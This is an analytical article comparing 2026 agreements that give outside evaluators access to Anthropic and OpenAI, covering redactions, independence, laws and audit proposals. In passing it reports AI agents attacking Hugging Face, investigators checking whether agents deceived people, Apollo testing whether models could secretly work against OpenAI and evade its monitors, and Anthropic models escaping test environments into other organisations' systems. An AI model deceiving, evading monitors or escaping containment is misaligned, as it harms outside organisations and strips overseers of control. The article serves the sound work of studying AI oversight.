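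Evaluators faced tighter limits on what they could publish in another exercise at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that stayed in the building. They wrote a 61-page report for the company and agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

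### The promises of September 2026

Dario Amodei called for evaluators inside AI companies in his essay of 12 September and named METR as a suitable one, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Six days later, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would evaluate Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

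On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for evaluators who were "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluating organisations to meet at least three conditions:

- no frontier AI company owns or governs them
- they do no other significant business with the companies
- they accept no payment or reward that depends on what they find

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture had run a joint business group with Anthropic since the previous December. According to NPR, the group promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies, and neither company's press release mentioned a possible conflict of interest. An Accenture evaluator who found something alarming could hurt sales elsewhere in the firm. The letter did not rule out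 every payment from an AI company, so Anthropic's funding of the evaluation would not by itself break the letter's conditions.

On 29 September, President Trump presented a voluntary accord to AI executives at the White House, and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

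As written, the accord requires much less than Altman had promised. A company could probably honour it by hiring one evaluator for one narrow task. When OpenAI announced its own evaluators in November, it said they fulfilled its commitments under the accord. Zvi Mowshowitz found that plausible, but thought the programme fell well short of Altman's pledge.

### Six agreements compared

METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, gives outsiders the most freedom. CNA reports that METR can publish independent assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the redaction, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR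 employee-level access*.

Anthropic is creating three levels of outside assessment, and in October METR was the only evaluator at the highest level. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce develops ways to evaluate and understand models, and Goodfire studies their inner workings.

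| | What the evaluators examine | Length and funding | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | METR uses its own money | Findings without approval, after limited redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, with employee-like access | Investment planned over five years; Anthropic pays | Anthropic said reporting standards weren't settled |
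| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months | Two reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Short pilot; METR takes no payment | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
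| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Short pilot | General findings as the work progresses |

These organisations don't all do the same job. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. The work could make the models safer, but a company that hires a specialist to help its staff has not necessarily submitted to external oversight.

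### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI's outside assessors have less access to staff and internal discussions than a company employee usually has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessing organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where staff message one another.

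Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An unapproved employee who is worried about a model therefore can't discuss it in depth with Apollo without OpenAI knowing first, which may be enough to prevent the conversation. Staff already had reason to be cautious after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. A year earlier, OpenAI had written in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments "protect against blind spots". Von Arx argues for interviewing employees on the grounds that they know where the blind spots are.

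Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but could not repeat the engineer's claim. The rule is defensible, because engineers can be mistaken and a published error could damage both organisations. How much it restricts Apollo depends on how complete the records are.

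METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement on its scope. Mowshowitz objected mainly that none of the four evaluators would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety practices and commitments.

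OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to staff who weren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company also wanted to balance access against security and confidentiality.

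These are good reasons to start carefully, and evaluators still have much more access than they did before. But the reasons don't show that OpenAI kept its promise, because Altman had not described employee-like access as a distant goal. OpenAI also can't easily argue that wider access was impossible, since Anthropic has similar secrets and had given METR more freedom a month earlier.

### A report without most of its evidence

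From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could see test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and data on training efficiency, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes these terms.

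METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it thought the true figure might be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It also concluded that the use of AI in research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could only tell readers that this had happened and that some of its conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

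METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other researchers can't check how METR weighed evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement.

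The safety reason for withholding the full report is plausible, because a method that speeds up AI research would be useful to a less careful company. But withholding the report also serves Anthropic's commercial interest. A government body with a duty of confidentiality could read it in full without revealing anything to competitors. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the report.

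Even with these redactions, METR's work revealed more about the acceleration of research at Anthropic than the risk report the company had published in August. METR compared the report's public and private versions and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra of METR then checked the new findings against Anthropic's safety policy and thought that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood.

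McCandlish also said this project began well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them. Anthropic could redact anything in the November report, whereas the October agreement limits redactions to certain categories. Figures on how efficiently a company trains its models don't clearly fit any of the categories CNA lists. We'll learn more about the October agreement when METR wants to publish something Anthropic would prefer to keep private.

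### Can evaluators judge companies they depend on?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. Donors pay for most of its work, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

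METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, including about $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face investigation alone. It said in another report that this benefit and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with people who work for them. METR has a conflict of interest policy and publishes the conflicts it can't avoid.

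The May review is some evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic, and the November report said the company had understated a risk. These cases don't rule out milder forms of leniency, such as softer wording or unasked questions. METR's footnote about the Hugging Face inquiry suggests we should worry more about this leniency than about invented findings.

Evaluators without such ties would be hard to find, because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. The nuclear industry accepts such ties among its inspectors, but it also has a government regulator.

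Companies also fear that evaluators working inside them could take secrets to competitors, according to a Reuters report cited by CNA. METR tries to reduce this risk by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. On the most sensitive projects, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes nothing sensitive was reached. AI companies can reasonably ask evaluators for good security, but weak security would not justify keeping an evaluator's conclusions from the public.

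### What does the law require?

No American law in force in 2026 required AI companies to hire outside evaluators. Illinois will be the first state to require it. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, explains that large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require developers to disclose information, and neither requires an annual outside audit. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

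The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, NPR reports. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* by The Next Web (2026).

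Until the Illinois audits begin, American oversight depends mainly on promises that companies can change. Anthropic, which takes pride in its caution, promised in 2023 to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Less than two and a half years later, in February 2026, it removed its commitment to do so unilaterally. OpenAI announced a narrower programme only nine weeks after Altman pledged employee-like access.

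The agreements with evaluators may be more durable, because an evaluator can complain publicly if a company breaks one. But most are short, and OpenAI has no obligation to offer Apollo another four months.

### Proposals for stronger audits

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for investigating incidents that METR published in July 2026, before its work on the Hugging Face attack. Investigators would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and whether the agents tried to deceive people. They would also look for the cause, such as a training run that had rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the company's remedy would work. METR thought a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Its investigators then spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company's planned remedies were outside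 the investigation's scope.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, where the airline can't choose which dates investigators examine. If companies would not agree to this, the commenter suggested, the law could require it after any incident above a certain severity.

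Anthropic compared its agreement with METR to bank supervision, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison helps describe METR's access but is misleading about its power, because the inspectors work for a government agency that can penalise the bank, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. If a law required an audit but let each company choose the auditor and the questions, a company could comply by having a respected firm check one harmless part of its work every year, and it could truthfully say it had been audited.

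Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. Donations have kept METR independent of AI companies' money, but donors can lose interest, and few organisations could raise as much. A compulsory fee paid into a common fund would let evaluators work at a company without relying on it for their income. Anthropic has suggested a similar arrangement for the long term.

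Some company bodies have the power to bring in outsiders but don't use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of its risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. METR still reviewed two sections of that report.

### Do these arrangements meet the conditions for acceptance?

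Six conditions were often present when medicine, nuclear power and aviation accepted strict oversight. AI companies clearly meet the first, a public failure. CNBC wrote in October that evaluators had been in a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry only two months earlier. Anthropic had its own failure when its models escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. METR is investigating those incidents. But Anthropic had let METR review its risk reports since 2025, so the events of 2026 can't fully explain its openness.

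The second condition, shared consequences, only partly holds. A disaster at one AI company could bring strict laws for all of them, which gives each a reason to want its rivals inspected. But McCandlish removed evidence from METR's report partly to keep it from rivals. American nuclear companies, by contrast, can learn from one another's inspections without giving away a valuable product.

The third condition is credible expertise, and the evaluators have plenty of it. OpenAI's staff answered METR's questions at length, and Anthropic assigned two of its most knowledgeable researchers to work with METR. The public disputes have been about secrecy and scope, and neither company has publicly claimed that METR doesn't understand its work.

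The fourth condition, independently collected data, is harder to find. In both the Hugging Face inquiry and the study of Anthropic's research, company staff gathered much of the evidence. METR's new assignment at OpenAI should improve on this because METR can choose its own searches and experiments within the training run.

The companies differ most on the fifth condition, protected reporting. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR much as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, although some subjects are off limits. OpenAI requires approval or notice before staff have substantive conversations with Apollo. Neither arrangement works like NASA's reporting programme, which removes a pilot's name before anyone in authority sees the report.

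Almost no outside evaluation of AI companies meets the sixth condition, that a sanction be available if it's needed. If METR finds that a model is dangerous, it can publish a warning and hope that customers or politicians react, but it can't delay a release or order a company to fix a fault. The nuclear industry's inspectors had the same problem at Peach Bottom until the government closed the plant.

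### Who decides what outsiders can see?

Managers seem to have set most of the limits. At OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR needed more access, while a vice president wanted to protect the company's intellectual property. At Anthropic, McCandlish defended the redactions, but he is harder to classify because he leads safety work and also co-founded the company. Both companies gave reasons that were mainly about competitors, which fits a commercial explanation much better than one based on a professional culture that resents outsiders.

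Lawyers' influence is harder to see. Anthropic's exceptions for customer data and privileged information look like lawyers' work, as does OpenAI's demand for formal confirmation of what employees say. The exception for privileged information may matter most after a serious incident. Companies often have lawyers lead internal investigations, which can make the findings privileged, and Anthropic could then keep those findings out of METR's report.

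Researchers' own attitudes are less clear. Those who have spoken publicly mostly work on safety and wanted evaluators to have more access. Researchers who work on making models more capable might resent outside questions as much as some surgeons do, but they would have little reason to complain while managers were already limiting those questions.

Outside auditors tried to negotiate small improvements in their access at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers the company dismissed, said he asked colleagues at the time why they were having these conversations at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.
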